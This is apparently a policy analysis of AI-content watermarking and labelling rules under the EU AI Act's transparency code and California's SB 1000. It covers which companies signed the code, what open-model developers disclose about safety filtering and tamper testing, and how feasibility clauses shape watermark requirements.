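By November 18, 2026, the part of the code that covers marking had 103 signatories, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). They include several companies that release open models: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Bria.ai and Black Forest Labs, which makes the image generator FLUX.

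The list of signatories doesn't include Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Amazon, NVIDIA or Stability AI. In Raschka's December comparison, Moonshot had the best open model and Amazon had the best American one. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with Article 50 when they provide AI systems in the EU.

The legal duty applies only to providers of systems, but the Commission also invites model developers to sign because they can help others comply. Signing doesn't commit them to marking open weights, so a company could sign, watermark everything its own chatbot writes, and still release open models with no mark.

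### What developers report

Casper and colleagues reviewed what developers had reported about the ten most downloaded open language model families of 2025. The developers of six mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing before release what happened when someone tampered with the model. No developer mentioned tamper-resistant training or any method for tracing the model or its output.

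A developer may have used a method without reporting it, and might have a reason to keep a watermark secret. Casper and colleagues note that even reports that mention filtering often leave out how much data the developer removed and how much computing power the filtering used. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a developer removed nearly everything on a dangerous subject or just a few websites.

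The lack of tamper-resistant training is understandable, since outside testers have broken the existing methods and some of them make models noticeably worse. The lack of tampering tests is harder to excuse, because developers can run them on a finished model without changing it, and even an inexpensive test would show whether a safeguard fails at the first attempt. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may miss dangerous abilities or have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that only look good in evaluations.

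Z.ai's launch of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 followed much the same pattern, since the safeguards the company described all depend on users leaving the system unchanged. GLM-5.3 is among the most capable open models, though one release isn't enough to establish what the whole industry is doing.

### What counts as feasible

Both laws require only what is technically feasible, and the EU rule also takes cost into account. California's original Act required the mark to carry its details only where this was "technically feasible and reasonable", but SB 1000 dropped "reasonable". Read literally, California's rule could require a method that works but is very expensive, such as retraining a music generator from scratch on watermarked recordings, though a court might not read it so strictly.

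Supporters can argue that feasibility clauses push developers toward better marks, because the standard rises as the technology improves. Lawmakers also don't have to choose a method that may soon be out of date. SB 1000's findings call for rules that are "adaptive and technologically agnostic". Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the AI Office will review the code at least every two years. There is some evidence that legal pressure works, at least on closed services, since Anthropic introduced its text watermark to comply with the AI Act.

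The opposite concern is that these clauses let lawmakers write as if permanent marks existed. The California committee's analysis calls watermarking a technology "in its infancy" and warns that people can strip marks fairly easily with screenshots, compression or photo editors. This is too pessimistic about the best image watermarks, which often survive cropping and compression in tests. But those tests covered edits to finished pictures, and no method has produced a permanent mark in a model that users can retrain or take apart.

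People could also draw the wrong conclusion from a missing mark. Senator Becker, who wrote SB 1000, argued that visible labels can imply that unlabelled content is authentic, and gave this as one reason to change the original Act. Hidden marks carry the same risk. If the public believes that the law has made marks permanent, a fake from an altered open model may seem more convincing because the checking tool finds no mark.

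Feasibility clauses are more likely to improve marks on images than on text. A regulator can point to published methods for marking an image model's weights and ask why a developer supplied only a removable script. With text, a developer can fairly answer that no known mark reliably survives fine-tuning. Regulators will have to specify which changes to a model a mark should withstand. Otherwise, a developer can argue that a weak mark is enough because no permanent one is feasible.
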